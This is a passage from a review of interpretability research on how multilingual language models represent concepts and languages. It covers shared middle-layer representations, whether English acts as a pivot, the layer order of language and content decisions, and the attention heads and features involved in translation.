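As long as the patching began by about layer 15, the model gave the right Chinese word from the averaged state, and with a higher probability than when the state came from a single prompt. If concept and language were entangled, the average would be a blend of five different things, and a process built for French input should have struggled with it. The higher probability came from mixing languages, because averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in other models, including Llama-2 70B and Aya-23 8B, a model designed to be multilingual.

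They also put averaged states into a prompt for a dictionary definition. The resulting definitions were as close to real ones as those the model wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. The average therefore holds enough meaning to guide a whole phrase, not only the first token of a translation.

These experiments are strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, but the middle layers could still work in English. If the early layers converted the German "Zitrone", the Spanish "limón" and the other words for lemon into the same English-like code, averaging five copies would give that same code, and the model would pass the test just as easily. The experiments also used only simple concepts. Dumas and colleagues mention the German word "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as one that might behave differently.

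Models trained on other mixes of languages offer a better test of whether the shared form has to be English. Wu and colleagues compared four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a fairly balanced mixture. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through each model and measured how much more similar the states were for translations than for unrelated sentences. The difference was largest in the middle layers, and BLOOM showed it too.

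They then used the logit lens to estimate which language the states were closest to on 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. When the Llama models read Chinese, their states were closest to English in the middle layers and to Chinese only in the final ones. When Baichuan-2 read English, its states were closest to Chinese in the middle layers and to English at the end. BLOOM's states were not clearly closest to any language, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. So BLOOM's states for translations resemble each other but not the words of any particular language. These results fit the idea that the models have a shared space, which moves closer to one language when that language dominates training.

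Wu and colleagues call the shared space a semantic hub, after a theory in neuroscience that one region of the human brain integrates meaning from the different senses. They argue that it extends beyond languages to code, arithmetic, images and sound. In one intervention, they used English words to change a Llama model's calculation in digits. The model was about to continue "4=1+" with "3", and they added a vector to make it write "2" instead. They calculated the vector from English phrases that break off just before the word "two" or "three", such as "Eight equals to five plus". At the best settings, in more than 90% of cases, the model wrote "2" and then "+1", which made the sum correct.

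*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* controls the training mixture directly. Its researchers trained small models from scratch, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%, and the other four languages split the rest evenly. One further model saw no English at all. For each transcoder feature, they calculated how evenly its activations were spread over the languages:

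> multilingual score = −Σ p · log p / log 5

Here p is the share of the feature's activations that falls in one language, and the sum runs over all five. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, higher in the middle and lower again towards the end. Meta's much larger Llama-3.2-1B had the same curve, as did the model without English, which peaked at layers 5 and 6 of 12. A shared middle stage can therefore form without English and without any dominant language. It seems to need some depth, because models with only four layers had similar scores across layers. Cross-layer transcoders can place a step at the wrong depth, so these scores are better evidence that shared features exist than of the exact layers they occupy.

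English still had an influence, and the overlap between its features and those of the other languages grew from 77% to 84% as its share of the training text rose. The researchers also found features in the last layers that respond to most of the text in a single language. When they switched off one language's features and added another's, the corresponding word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, although making it the top prediction often took further changes. This supports a language-specific stage after the shared one, at least in small models.

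In 2025, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* extended the evidence to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, studied mostly with transcoder features. Features near the input and output tend to be specific to one language, while many in the middle layers respond to the same content in several. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a test in which researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found the same core features active each time.

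The researchers could change one element of such a prompt at a time. When they replaced the request for an opposite with a request for a synonym, the word "small" with "hot", or one language with another, the answer changed to match. These interventions are more direct evidence than overlap alone. However, some required about four times a feature's normal strength, so the features may be only part of the mechanism.

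Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that a text and its translation also share a larger fraction of their active features when the text is longer. They measured this overlap by dividing the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one. For example, if an English text and its French translation activate 60 features each and have 40 in common, the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5.

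Features that respond to position or fire at random might have produced this result. To check, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they usually overlapped less. They conclude that the model builds up a richer shared representation as it reads, though they present this as preliminary. If they are right, experiments on single words may underestimate how much languages share.

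### Different tests on the same states

These studies mostly use different models, prompts and methods, so it is hard to tell why they disagree. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined whether the tests used to identify a model's latent language measure the same thing. They applied several tests to the same internal states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages.

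One of their tests looks only at the geometry of the states. For each layer, they ran up to 100 sentences per language through the model and described the resulting cloud of states for each language by a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve. The set of these distributions is called a Gaussian mixture. For a new state h, the test calculates how well it fits each cloud:

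> probability of French = fit of h to French / sum of the fits of h to all the languages

The probability that a state is French can be calculated without using any words. For example, if each state were a single number, with English states centred on 0, French states centred on 4, and a standard deviation of 1 for both, a state of 3 would have a 98% probability of being French. A state of 2 would be equally likely to be English or French.

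The decoding tests use words to identify the language. When the correct answer is known, as in single-word translation, Bayazit and colleagues take each language in turn and add up the lens's probabilities for all tokens that could begin the answer in that language. For open-ended text, they generate a short continuation from an intermediate state, and a separate program identifies its language. They do this with both the logit lens and the tuned lens.

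The tests gave systematically different results. On exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary lens gave much more weight to English than the Gaussian mixture did. The mixture favoured the language of the question, especially at relative depths between 0.5 and 0.75. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. The tuned lens also shifted the result from English towards the language of the question.

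The output head explains much of the ordinary lens's preference for English. As in the flower example, a state with no specifically English component can still give an English word the highest score if English output vectors line up best with the model's concepts. The test setting also matters, because any word in the vocabulary can rank first in open-ended text, whereas single-word translation compares only known answers. Bayazit and colleagues found that the lens assigned substantially more weight to English in the open-ended setting.

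The other two tests also have biases. The tuned lens may turn an English intermediate state into the language of the output, as Wendler and colleagues feared. The Gaussian mixture learns from states the model produces while reading each language, so it may pick up traces of the input that no longer matter for the computation. It also has no option for "no language", because its probabilities always add up to 1.

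A high probability from the mixture can also be misleading because the version that Bayazit and colleagues used treats the dimensions as independent, so small differences between languages add up. If a state fits French better than English by an average of 0.02 log units per dimension across 500 dimensions, the total difference is 10 log units. French then comes out about 22,000 times as likely, even though the state could be nearly the same in both languages.

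Each test's results also depend on the model. Bayazit and colleagues give the most detail on four models: Aya-23 and Apertus, which are multilingual by design, and Llama-2 and OLMo-2, which have mainly English training data.

| Model | Decoding tests | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | English stays a strong competitor even in translation between two other languages | Confidence falls early and recovers later; mismatches go to English and to other languages |
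| Aya-23-8B | English competes less | Confidence falls early and recovers later; English matches rise markedly for a stretch of layers |
| Apertus-8B | English competes least, and the target language rises earlier | Confidence stays low until late; mismatches are almost all with languages other than English |
| OLMo-2-7B | A language other than that of the text leads moderately often | One language clearly leads through almost the whole stack |

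A mismatch here means that the best-fitting language isn't the language of the text. The geometric test does detect English in Aya-23, so an inability to detect English doesn't fully explain why its results differ from the lens's. In Apertus, both tests indicate that English matters little, but the mixture sometimes favours a language that is neither English nor the language of the question. OLMo-2 is the exception because its states remain clearly separated by language from early on, even though its training was English-centred.

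Bayazit and colleagues counted how often the geometric and decoding tests gave the same leading language in ten saved versions each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion training tokens to about 4 trillion. Agreement stayed low throughout training in both models, especially in Apertus. In OLMo-2, the geometric test's mixture already gave a clear result at the first saved version, whereas the decoding test settled over the first 20 to 30% of training. In Apertus, the results of both tests changed abruptly between about 20 and 40% of training, mostly in the late layers, but the tests still disagreed about the leading language.

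The subject of the questions made little difference, and neither did training the models to follow instructions. This makes it less likely that the disagreement comes from an unlucky choice of prompts. But Bayazit and colleagues ran no causal interventions, and nobody knows the true latent language of a state, if it has one, so they can't say which test is right, or whether any of them is. Most of their models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the pattern might differ in larger ones.

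### What remains in dispute

Much of the evidence from the logit lens, including Wendler and colleagues' curves, fits both an English pivot and language-neutral concepts that lie near English words, as do Dumas and colleagues' averages. The better evidence for a pivot is that English vectors steer other languages best and that blended states tend to produce English answers. BLOOM, Baichuan-2 and the small model that never saw English share states between languages without relying on English. They are the better evidence against a pivot, but they only show that a model can do without English, and one that learned almost entirely from English may still use it.

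Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. Anthropic found more sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in smaller models, whereas Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models share more and that larger ones have room for language-specific representations. Both could be right, because Anthropic measured feature overlap and Schut and colleagues looked for English words under the lens.

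The evidence on grammar is also mixed. Schut and colleagues rarely saw articles and prepositions pass through English, but they acknowledge concurrent work that found grammatical concepts shared across languages in two smaller models. These findings may be compatible, since a model could use one feature for plural nouns in French and English without the English word "the" appearing before it outputs "les".

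Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their results with those on language-neutral concepts. A model may encode a concept in several forms but use only some of them when it generates text. The results may also differ because the tasks do, since a translation prompt has one correct next word and an open-ended sentence has many. To test the first idea, one could remove the English part of the middle states while a model translates from French to Chinese. The translation should get worse if the model works through English, but not if its concepts only happen to lie near English words. It is hard to decide which part of a state is English, though, because the lens and the geometric test often give different results.

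## In what order does a model settle the language and the content of a translation?

When Dumas and colleagues swapped states between word-translation prompts, the output language changed at an earlier layer than the word did. The order is more complicated in tests on whole sentences and newer models, and English has a special role in it.

### When a model stops needing the examples

In an early experiment, Sia, Mueller and Duh looked for the depth at which a model has recognized that it should translate (*Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, 2024). They gave models five example translations followed by a new sentence. They labelled the texts only "Q:" and "A:", so in prompts without instructions, only the examples showed that the task was translation and which language to translate into. They then blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards.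 If the block started at layer 10, the rest of the prompt could use only the information that earlier layers had already copied from the examples.

Translations scored close to zero when the block began early. As it began later, the score rose steeply over a few middle layers, then levelled off well before the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, it levelled off at about layer 16 for translation from English into French and layer 13 for French into English. In BLOOM-3B it levelled off between layers 15 and 20 of 30, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B at about layer 25 of 32. Changing the number of examples given to BLOOM and GPT-Neo hardly changed the layer.

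These layers might simply be where the model stops using attention to the prompt. As a control, the researchers hid the sentence to be translated instead of the examples. Llama's score then began to rise much later, and often levelled off only a few layers before the end. The model therefore keeps reading the sentence long after it can do without the examples. A developer could use this to save computation by dropping the examples after layer 14:

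> saving = (layers skipped / all layers) × (examples / (examples + 1)) = (18 / 32) × (5 / 6) ≈ 0.47

The experiment treats "translate into French" as a single task, so it can't show whether the model registers the language before the content. English may be a special case, since models stopped needing the examples at an earlier layer when translating into English. Sia and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English in the training text.

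### One text, two language pairs

To separate language from content, Qian and Scherrer used texts that exist in many languages and compared a language pair that a model translates well with one that it translates badly. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, often translates a text into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. They saved the residual stream vector at the final colon of the Hindi prompt and copied it to the same position and layer in the Kashmiri prompt. Both prompts ask for English, so a change of output language can't explain any improvement in the translation.

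In other comparisons, the two prompts have different target languages, so a patch can change the output language. For example, both prompts might contain the same English text, but one is for a translation into Khmer, which the model writes badly, and the other is for a translation into Chinese. If the patched Khmer run starts to produce Chinese, the copied state has changed the language. Of the 22 comparisons, seven used prompts that shared a target language, nine used prompts that shared a source language, and six used prompts that shared neither. Each patch changed a single vector, only while the model was producing the first token of its translation.

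A patch from a successful run (the strong run) could help an unsuccessful one (the weak run) by supplying the content of the text, or merely by supplying a general signal such as "write English". Qian and Scherrer therefore compared four donors:

| Donor | What the weak run receives | What the donor isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The state from the strong run on the same text | Everything the strong run can supply, including content |
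| Shuffled | The state from a strong run on a different text | General signals, combined with the wrong content |
| Mean | The average state of all the strong runs, rescaled to a normal length | What the strong runs have in common |
| Mean difference | Its own state, plus the average strong state minus the average weak state | Whether adding one fixed direction is enough |

If all four donors have the same effect, the effect doesn't depend on the content of the text. If the matched donor does better than the shuffled one, the copied state must contain something specific to the text.

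They scored most translations with chrF++, a measure that Maja Popović introduced in 2017. It compares short sequences of characters and words in the translation with those in a human reference translation. Precision P is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. The score gives more weight to recall:

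> chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

For example, a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4 give a score of about 42. A translation in the wrong language scores very low even if its meaning is right, so switching to the correct language can raise the score by tens of points.

### English, then content, then the requested language

Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers. In six comparisons, the strong prompt asked for English and the weak one for another language. Patching before layer 15 had almost no effect. The matched donor raised the score against the English reference by 8.0 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. The shuffled donor raised it by 7.8 and 28.5 points at the same layers, and the other two donors produced similar jumps. Between 68 and 94% of the outputs were then in English, depending on the comparison. Whether the donor state came from the right text made no measurable difference at these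 layers.

The content began to matter at layer 17. In the seven comparisons where both prompts specified the same language, the matched donor's lead over the shuffled one grew from 0.43 points at layer 16 to 4.43 at layer 17. A state from the wrong text made the translations worse, while the matched state improved them only slightly because the weak run's output was already in the right language.

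Reading-comprehension questions with four possible answers showed a sharper change. Qian and Scherrer chose questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language but wrongly in another, and copied the state at the end of the prompt from the successful run into the failed one. Accuracy was 0.22 when they patched layer 16 and 0.71 when they patched layer 17. With shuffled and mean donors, it stayed at about the 0.25 expected from guessing. The patched run also chose the same letter as the successful run in 80% of cases at layer 17, up from 30% at layer 16, so the state may have transferred a finished answer more than an understanding of the passage. In either case, the state at layer 17 carried something specific to the question that it had not carried at layer 16.

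When the strong prompt asked for a language other than English, patching usually changed the output language only at layers 22 to 24, if at all. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model defaults to English in its middle layers, whatever language is requested, and makes its final choice of language later, when the request takes effect.

The switch to English at layers 15 and 16 doesn't by itself show that English is the default, because every donor in that test came from a prompt that asked for English. The donors could have transferred that request, but then requests for Russian or Hindi should have transferred at the same layers, and they generally didn't. Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to unpatched prompts that asked for a translation from English into Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The total probability of common English function words rose from 0.01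 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 near the end. This is weaker evidence, since the source text was English and the lens tends to favour English.

Qian and Scherrer found the same early switch for other well-resourced languages in the Latin script, and describe the signal as a default towards this whole group rather than English alone. Kashmiri was another exception, because Gemma writes it so poorly that all four donors could displace it together at layer 17.

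The evidence for the final choice is thinner, because few outputs changed language. The highest rates were 44% from Khmer to Chinese and 42% from Khmer to Hindi. Between closely related languages, 12% (about 18 of 148 texts) switched from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% (about 12 of 151) from Ukrainian to Russian. The texts that did switch typically did so at layer 24. Logit lens results from ordinary runs support a similar depth. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had a total probability of at most 0.10 until layer 23, then 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at the last layer.

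### The same order in three models

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on two larger models. The table gives the layer where each effect began, with its relative depth in brackets. The figures for the final choice come from the two comparisons of closely related languages.

| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Final choice of language | Matched minus shuffled at the content layer |
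|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 (0.47) | 17 (0.50) | 24 (0.71) | 4.43 chrF++ |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 (0.56) | 19 (0.59) | 28 (0.88) | 3.63 chrF++ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 (0.41) | 14 (0.44) | 24 (0.75) | 2.06 chrF++ |

The order is the same in all three models, but the depths differ. Content appears at a relative depth of 0.5 in Gemma, earlier in Llama and later in Qwen. Even Qwen's switch to English comes at a greater relative depth than content does in either of the other models.

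Llama also changes more gradually, with the effect of the English donors building up over layers 10 to 13 instead of jumping at one layer. The matched donor already has a small but statistically significant lead of 0.74 points at layer 13. This lead is only 1.6% of the total effect at that layer, compared with 13% at layer 14, so content still becomes more important after the switch to English, but it would be an exaggeration to call the two separate steps in Llama.

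Qian and Scherrer patched only the last position, one layer at a time, so the table shows when information becomes causally effective there. They stress that the model may already hold the information elsewhere. For example, Sia and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could translate into French almost normally without attending to the examples after about layer 16, so other parts of the prompt must have encoded the target language by then. Yet in the comparisons of related languages, a request took effect at the last position only from layer 24. *Translation Heads* (2026) patches individual attention heads to find the components responsible.

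Qian and Scherrer claim only that the order recurs, not that the exact layers hold in other models. All three models they tested are base models without instruction tuning. They chose the texts with xCOMET-XL, an automatic quality score that may be less reliable for languages with little training data. The order of English and content is better supported than the depth of the final choice, because the order appears in far more of the patched outputs and, in Gemma, in two different tasks.

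### A direction without matching features

The mean-difference donor adds the same vector to every text's state, and this switched most outputs to English. The English signal therefore works as a single direction in the residual stream. Qian and Scherrer tested whether sparse autoencoder features could reproduce this signal. For each layer, they chose three to seven features linked to the languages involved, checking by hand which texts activated them. They then removed the features of the weak run's language, added those of the strong run's language, or did both.

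None of these changes switched Gemma to English. Only 0 to 5% of the outputs were in English, the same as without intervention. Using up to 100 features, a smaller dictionary or four times the strength didn't help. The features also described the direction poorly at the layers where it mattered. The 50 best features reconstructed 80% of its squared length at layer 13, 48% at layer 15, 54% at layer 16 and 76% at layer 17.

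In Gemma, the English signal affects the output even though the features represent it poorly. Closely related languages showed the opposite pattern. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features could reconstruct 91 to 95% of the direction that separates Nynorsk from Swedish prompts, or Ukrainian from Russian ones. But changing those features at the last position didn't change the output language, and even copying the whole state rarely did.

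The features were more useful for checking at which layer content arrives. Qian and Scherrer removed the text-specific features from each matched state, keeping only the features active in at least 90% of the strong runs. At layer 16 this improved the score by 4.60 points, as if the text-specific features had been noise. At layer 17 it lowered the score by 3.58 points, and at layer 28 by 18.48. Text-specific features therefore start to help at the same layer where the matched donor starts to outperform the shuffled one.

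All of these results depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the original state:

> fidelity = 1 − length of the error / length of the original state

Gemma's autoencoders had a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96 at the layers tested, but part of the English signal could still lie in what they fail to reconstruct, which no feature can change. In Qwen, fidelity was 0.45 to 0.73. Its features also failed to produce English, but reconstruction errors dominated the test of text-specific features. In Llama, fidelity was 0.26 to 0.55, too low for the researchers to run the English test. The failure in Gemma shows that these autoencoders don't capture the switch, but better ones might.

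### Tuning only the last layers

If a model settles its output language late, changing only its last layers might stop it from answering in the wrong language. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LINGUAMAP* on BLOOM-7.1B and Qwen-3-32B, which is larger than most models studied in this field. Qwen often answered correctly but in English. On general-knowledge questions in other languages with English instructions, it gave the right answer 60.5% of the time but used the language of the question only 8.4% of the time.

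They applied the logit lens at every layer and ran a language-identification program on the resulting words. In Qwen, English dominated until about layer 55 of 64 (a relative depth of 0.86), after which the language of the question gained probability. In BLOOM, when the whole prompt was in one language other than English, that language had a high probability in the early layers, weakened in the middle and recovered after layer 20 of 30, while English stayed below 0.1 throughout. So not every multilingual model defaults to English at some stage, at least as measured by the logit lens.

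Tamo and colleagues then trained only the last two layers of Qwen and the last layer of BLOOM. The training data consisted of business questions in five languages, with step-by-step reasoning in the language of each question. On questions from other subjects, again with English instructions, the results for Qwen were:

| Layers trained | Answers in the right language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
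| None | 8.4% | 60.5% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% |
| Random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% |

Training only the last two layers, which hold 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters, corrected the language almost as well as training the whole model. BLOOM's use of the right language rose from 29.5% to 98.7%, but it still answered few questions correctly. The training changed the language probabilities mainly in the late layers and left the middle layers as similar across languages as before.

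This shows that the last layers can control the output language, but not that they do so in the model before this training. Training a random selection of layers produced the right language nearly as often, so other layers can learn to do it too. The advantage of training the last layers was that the model could still answer the questions. A fairer comparison would train two adjacent layers in the middle of the stack. The method can also be fragile. When the researchers trained Qwen's last four layers for five passes through the data, the model answered only about 2% of the test questions correctly.

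Sia and colleagues had found almost the opposite pattern. They made small adjustments to one layer at a time so that Llama-3.1-8B would translate without instructions or examples. Adjusting the early and middle layers, before the point where the model could do without examples, worked best, and adjusting late layers helped much less. The difference between the two tasks may explain this. Qwen's prompts already contained a question in the right language, so the last layers only had to learn to answer in it. Llama had to learn to translate without being told to, and a change in the last layers may come too late for that.

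### Does the order conflict with the word-level results?

Dumas and colleagues found that a model settles on the requested language before the content, whereas Qian and Scherrer found that it defaults to English first, then settles the content, and often settles on the requested language well after that. In Llama-2-7B, the last position seems to hold nothing specific to the translation before layer 12. When Dumas and colleagues replaced its state at layers 0 to 11 with one from a prompt of random words in random languages, the model translated as accurately as before.

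The choice of languages may explain much of the disagreement. The donor prompts in the word-level swap specified Italian, a well-resourced language in the Latin script, and Qian and Scherrer found that such languages, like English, switch early. The late switches they found mostly involve Chinese, Hindi, Russian and pairs of closely related languages. Repeating the word-level swap with a donor prompt that specifies Russian would test this explanation. If the explanation is right, the early layers that transferred Italian would not transfer Russian.

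The two experiments also measure changes differently. Dumas and colleagues added up the probabilities of the known translations of a word, so they could detect a change in the next token. Qian and Scherrer counted a switch only when the generated text changed language, even though they patched only the first step of generation. At later steps, the model can read the requested language from the prompt again and return to it. Some of their late or missing switches may therefore reflect the model's ability to recover from a patch.

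*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patched states between translation prompts and separately tracked the word order, language and meaning of the next token. Word order here means, for example, whether the adjective comes first, as in English "red flower", or the noun does, as in French "fleur rouge". Word order changed first, then language, then meaning. This supports the word-level finding that models settle language before meaning, and adds word order as an earlier step.

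The separation is clearer in some models than in others. Dumas and colleagues found that at the layers where a patch changed the language but not the word, the effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B than in Llama-2. This suggests that these models process language and content closer together, which fits the gradual transitions that Qian and Scherrer saw in Llama-3.1-8B. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on multilingual fact recall where content came before language.

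## Which attention heads and features carry out translation?

The experiments on language and content mostly replaced the whole state at a layer. To find out which parts of a model supply the information in that state, researchers intervene on single attention heads, MLPs or sparse autoencoder features. They generally find that only a few heads matter much, and that these are largely the same across language pairs. It is less clear whether these heads are specialized for translation or do more general work.

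### Heads that matter for a single word

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, applied path patching to Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. A typical prompt asked for the Chinese word for "cloud". In a second version, they replaced the name of the target language with "Nothing", so that the prompt no longer asked for a translation. They then put one head's output from the second version into the normal run, held the other heads fixed, and measured the change in the correct word's logit:

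> effect of a head = (patched logit − original logit) / original logit

A head counted as crucial if it changed the logit by more than 1% of its original value. Fewer than 5% of the heads qualified, and they were concentrated in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Translation directions with the same source or target language shared more than 60% of their crucial heads, and reversed pairs such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese shared more than 70%.

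When the researchers replaced the crucial heads' outputs with averages, translation accuracy fell sharply, whereas doing the same to random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. Some of the crucial heads focused on the word to be translated, some on language names and punctuation, and others on neighbouring tokens. MLPs had almost no effect before layer 15 but a growing one afterwards, and the last layer's MLP changed the logit by 70%. However, an MLP so close to the output head might matter just as much for predictions unrelated to translation.

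Zhang and colleagues also trained only the 64 most important heads on translation data. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a reference translation. From Chinese into English, the score rose from 15.6 to 21.3, slightly above the 20.4 they got by training the whole model. But choosing the right heads explains only part of such gains. From German into English, training crucial heads raised the score from 24.8 to 37.1, while training the same number of randomly chosen parameters raised it to 32.5.

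### Separate heads for language and meaning

The altered prompts in that study removed the request for Chinese but kept the word "cloud", so they were better suited to finding heads that carry the request than heads that carry the meaning. *Translation Heads* tests for the two separately, using whole sentences. Its researchers gave models five example translations with no instructions, then corrupted the examples in one of two ways. To remove the target language, they put the translations into a mixture of other languages. To remove the link in meaning, they replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the target language.

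They then restored one head at a time to its average output on intact prompts:

> effect of a head = log p(correct token, head restored) − log p(correct token, head not restored)

If restoring a head raises the correct token's probability from 10% to 20%, the effect is log 2, or about 0.69. Heads that help after the first kind of corruption are called language heads, and those that help after the second are called translation heads.

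In Gemma-3-12B, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. They were largely the same for all 20 translation directions tested between English and ten other languages. The top 5% of language heads and the top 5% of translation heads were mostly different, but they overlapped more than chance would predict. Their overlap was 0.13 (shared heads divided by all heads on either list). At that level, two lists of 40 heads would share about 9, compared with about 2 for random lists.

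To test whether these heads are enough to produce translation, the researchers gave the model a sentence without examples or instructions and added the heads' average outputs to the residual stream. When they did this with 1% of the heads from each group, Gemma-3-12B translated about as well as when it was told what to do. It averaged a BLEU score of 34.9 when translating from English, compared with 37.5 when it was given five examples.

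Adding only one group's outputs usually worked worse than adding both. With translation heads alone, the model often produced a good translation in the wrong language, such as Chinese instead of French. With language heads alone, it wrote French but sometimes answered only "Vrai" ("true"). The separation wasn't complete, though, since language heads alone produced an accurate French translation in three of the paper's five examples.

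The researchers also set the heads' outputs to zero while the model followed ordinary translation instructions. The results depended on the direction:

| Heads removed | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses, and the model mixes languages within a sentence | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
| Translation heads | Quality declines gradually, and the model often repeats the source or translates badly | Quality collapses, but the output stays in English |

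Removing random heads did much less damage. The asymmetry suggests that English is the default and that language heads override it, which fits the early switch to English that Qian and Scherrer found. The heads' outputs also support their different roles. When the researchers applied the output head to the average output of Gemma-3-4B's top language head, they got words such as "French", "Québec" and "France" for translation into French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. The top translation head gave a mix of tokens in many scripts, largely the same across translation directions.

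The same method can classify the heads that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B. Four of their top five heads for English-to-Chinese translation were language heads, as expected from prompts that changed only the request. Their most important head, in the last layer, had almost no effect under the new test, so a head's importance depends partly on what the experimenter changes in the prompt.

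### Function vectors

Adding average head outputs to make a model perform a task is an established technique. Todd and colleagues introduced the function vector in 2024, which combines the outputs of several heads into a single vector:

> function vector v = sum of the selected heads' average outputs on prompts that demonstrate the task

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, built such vectors for translating English words into French, German or Spanish. To choose the heads, they shuffled the translations among the examples in a prompt, so that "cat" might be paired with the French for "house", and looked for heads that restored the right answer. They then added the vector at one layer, in proportion to the length of the state h:

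> new state = h + α · |h| · v / |v|

For example, if h has a length of 50 and α is 0.1, the added vector has a length of 5. The scaling is useful because states tend to grow longer with depth, so a vector of fixed length would have less influence in later layers.

The vectors were tested on translations of 120 English words into ten languages, using Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya. A vector built from one translation direction, such as English to French, moved the correct translations up the models' rankings in all ten languages. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. For "password", the vector raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" in Llama by 21 percentage points, and slightly raised the probabilities of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words.

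The vectors probably transfer between languages because they come from many of the same heads. All directions shared eight of their ten highest-ranked heads in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. The selection method may also have contributed. Shuffling the French translations destroys the correspondence between words but leaves them in French, so it favours heads that carry the correspondence over heads that carry the language. *Translation Heads* found similar transfer for sentences. It could combine the outputs of translation heads from one direction with those of language heads from another with little loss of quality, except when the directions involved languages that the model writes poorly, such as Wolof.

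When Laiyk and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the residual stream, correct translations ranked lower in every target language, but scores on general benchmarks changed by at most 1 to 2 points. This suggests that the direction is fairly specific to translation. However, a move from 10,000th to 5,000th place would be a large improvement on their main measure, even though the model would still be very unlikely to output the word. They also tested only single words and models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

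### Features that start a translation

Researchers can also use sparse autoencoder features to look for a signal that starts translation. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B-IT, a 26-layer model trained to follow instructions. They found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of English-to-Chinese translation prompts, then kept 45 whose effects on the residual stream pointed in nearly the same direction.

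Doubling the activation of one feature in layer 12 reduced the share of unfaithful Chinese translations from 19% to 10%. Unfaithful translations included answers in the wrong language, empty answers and refusals. The feature also helped with Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although the researchers had found it using only Chinese. A feature in layer 13 had similar effects. Switching off the selected features in layer 25, at the end of the model, raised the share of unfaithful translations by 48 percentage points and lowered COMET, an automatic quality score, by 8.5 points. Features that were often active but whose effects didn't align with the others made little difference.

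Wu and colleagues call these translation-initiation features because amplifying them makes the model more likely to introduce its answer with words such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the share of outputs with such an introduction rose from 46% to 77%. They argue that these words commit the model to translating. If so, the features help the model start translating but don't necessarily find the translated words. The layer-25 result is especially hard to interpret because features so close to the output may only control how an answer begins.

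### Dedicated machinery or general-purpose parts?

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* that a model translates with components that also serve other tasks, rather than with components used only for translation. In their account, the model reads the source sentence into a shared set of features and writes the translation from them, much as it reads and writes within one language.

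If this is right, a model's skill in each language should largely determine how well it translates between them. Brinton and colleagues measured BLEU between 24 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B and fitted a simple sum:

> BLEU for a pair ≈ overall average + effect of the source language + effect of the target language

If the average were 20, and Hindi as a source lowered it by 3 points while Spanish as a target raised it by 5, the prediction for Hindi to Spanish would be 22. The sum accounted for 93% of the variation between pairs in Llama and 88% in Aya. This suggests that the models have little separate machinery for each language pair. But a dedicated translation mechanism shared by all pairs would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two views.

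They also trained Llama further on text in Xhosa, a language of southern Africa. Ordinary Xhosa text, mixed with some English, French and German, raised its score for translating Xhosa into English from 16.8 to 24.8, almost exactly as much as training on paired sentences did. For translating English into Xhosa, ordinary text raised the score only from 1.4 to 2.5, while paired sentences raised it to 4.3. Learning to read a language seems to improve translation from it almost automatically, but translation into it may benefit more from training on paired sentences.

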